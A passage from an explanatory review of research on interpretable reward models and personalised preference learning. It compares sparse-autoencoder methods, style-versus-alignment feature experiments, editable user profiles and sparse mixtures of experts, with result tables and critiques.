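They then gave each frequent annotator a personal weight on this one feature and left the other weights at the crowd's values. With 16 conversations from each person, this raised the AUC on that person's other choices by 1.1 per cent, a small gain, but from changing only one weight. When there were few conversations, choosing those in which the feature was strongest also helped. A developer can use this method to personalise layout without personalising political features, which is difficult with a model whose features have no names.

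The study had too little data to estimate many personal weights at once, so it doesn't show how many of the 32 features matter to any one annotator. A test of sparse preferences would need to show this.

### Do reward models need the right features?

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on a language model's internal vectors. It compares how often each of the autoencoder's features is active in preferred and rejected responses, then keeps the 128 most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and SparseRM measures how far a response's vector points along each of the 256 directions. A small neural network turns these measurements into a score. The method trains less than 1 per cent as many parameters as ordinary reward models.

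The table shows how often the small network scored the preferred response higher, depending on its input. The language model was Gemma-2-9B.

| Input | Safety | Adversarial requests | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

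Selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding the right features. The model is also less sparse than its name suggests, because it replaces the feature strengths, which are mostly zero, with measurements that predicted better but are generally non-zero for every response.

SparseRM did slightly better where responses differed from its training data. Liu and colleagues used it to filter pairs of responses that a language model had written, then trained the language model on the remaining pairs. The resulting models scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than models trained on pairs filtered with the whole-vector version. They argue that the selected directions are more stable when the data change. That would be an advantage for a short list, but the differences are small, and Liu and colleagues reported the best of five training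 rounds for each method.

### Style or substance?

Ferrao and colleagues used dictionary features to examine what preference training changes. They froze two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained a small adapter that turns features up or down to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. A language model used the features' descriptions to identify style features, such as those for punctuation and lists, and alignment features, such as those for honesty and safety. The researchers then stopped the adapter from changing one group at a time and measured how much worse it did on its training objective.

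| Features the adapter can change | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Losing control of style features did about 37 times as much damage per feature as losing control of alignment features in the smaller model, and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters without access to style features, scores on a truthfulness test rose by 4.0 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger.

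This suggests that the training rewarded presentation more than honesty, though the adapter also badly damaged the models. The larger model's win rate on open-ended answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 76 per cent to zero. Removing style features raised the win rate only to 5.6 per cent. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features mix several concepts, so changing one to alter style also disrupts reasoning.

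An automatic reward model rated the responses in this experiment, so these preferences weren't people's either. The result is consistent with LMArena users' preference for headings and bold text, but it is direct evidence only of what an automatic reward model scores highly.

### Letting people edit what the model has inferred

A sparse autoencoder finds how texts differ, but someone must then work out which differences matter. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start instead with the reasons for a choice. For many pairs of options, they ask a language model why someone might choose each one, then have it condense the answers into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth and intensity of action for films. The model then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction in a 4,096-number embedding. The method doesn't use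 a sparse autoencoder, but it also produces a short list of readable candidate factors tied to directions in a vector.

The names let a person correct the estimate. After each choice, the program states what it would infer about the three dimensions on which the options stand out most, such as "you love action". In one version, the person keeps or removes each statement. In another, she can move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages her answers into a provisional weight θ̄ₖ for each dimension k, and chooses the final weights θ to minimise

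(misfit to her choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The last term pulls the estimate towards what she said, and μ sets how strongly. Both penalties use squares, so they rarely produce exact zeros. The list has only ten dimensions, but in this model all ten can still matter to every person.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered studies. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the program's accuracy at predicting a choice it had not used for fitting.

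| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus keeping or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Named dimensions, plus rating on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows are gains over named dimensions alone, and every figure except −0.7 is statistically significant. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Ten unnamed directions from principal component analysis predicted about as well as the named ones on films and slightly worse on dilemmas. So the names are useful mainly because they let people read and correct the weights without losing accuracy. These corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

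The program treats the removal of a statement as evidence that the factor has zero weight, which may explain the difference between keeping statements and rating them. If the program infers that the tenant likes high floors, and she removes that statement because she hates them, it moves its estimate towards zero when it should make it negative. The five-step scale lets her say that she dislikes high floors.

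Participants who kept or removed statements about films also preferred the resulting profile by 1.07 points on a six-point scale, although their edits hadn't made its predictions more accurate. An assistant therefore can't treat the tenant's approval of her profile as proof that it is right. Better predictions aren't conclusive either, because participants saw the statements between choices, which could have influenced their later choices.

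### How good are the features?

Even with a good autoencoder, the number of factors depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct features in Community Alignment with a dictionary of 32, and 72 with a dictionary of 128. A broad feature such as "practical advice" can split into several narrow ones, as the car buyer's idea of safety can. Larger dictionaries predicted choices no better across their datasets, which is a reason to prefer the shorter list, although it doesn't show that the shorter list matches how people think.

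The labels are often unreliable too. On average, only 19.6 of the 32 features had a description that passed the statistical check, though this was better than the 4.9 for principal component analysis. The average correlation between a description and its feature was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for only about a tenth of the feature's variation. The features themselves seem fairly stable, since most had a close counterpart when Movva and colleagues retrained the autoencoder on HH-RLHF from a different random start.

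Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, object that autoencoders learn features separately from the reward, so the features may not be relevant to preferences. They instead propose training 20 small reward functions, called experts, directly on people's choices. A router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt, and training penalties favor using few experts at a time and making the experts different from one another. They compared this method with WIMHF and SARM. SARM, introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), builds a pretrained autoencoder into a reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features.

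| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Correlation between labels and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 83.5% | – |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 83.8% | 0.38 |

The test is somewhat unfair to WIMHF. The data included mathematics problems, where the choice usually depends on which answer is correct, and Movva and colleagues had excluded such questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The rival's labels also describe the kind of request an expert handles, such as "asks for a summary", rather than the properties people like in a summary.

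The autoencoder features did better when the models had to adapt to a new preference, such as a liking for humour. After 50 examples, SARM's accuracy rose by 15 points to 64 per cent, and the sparse mixture's accuracy rose by 26 points to 72 per cent. A mixture without the sparsity and diversity penalties gained fewer than 10 points. But each preference was a single named attribute, and the sparse mixture gained only 2.5 points on simulated users with broader tastes.

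Wang and colleagues' objection is strongest for factors that are rare but decisive, such as damp for the tenant with asthma. Suppose two listings differ on four features by 5, 4, 3 and 2, and on damp by only 0.5, because one of them mentions a damp patch in half a sentence. If the features' directions are orthogonal, leaving out damp adds 0.25 to the squared error, which is less than half a per cent of the 54.25 that would result from leaving out all five. An autoencoder that can use only four features for this pair will therefore drop damp, and the regression on people's choices won't have it as an input.
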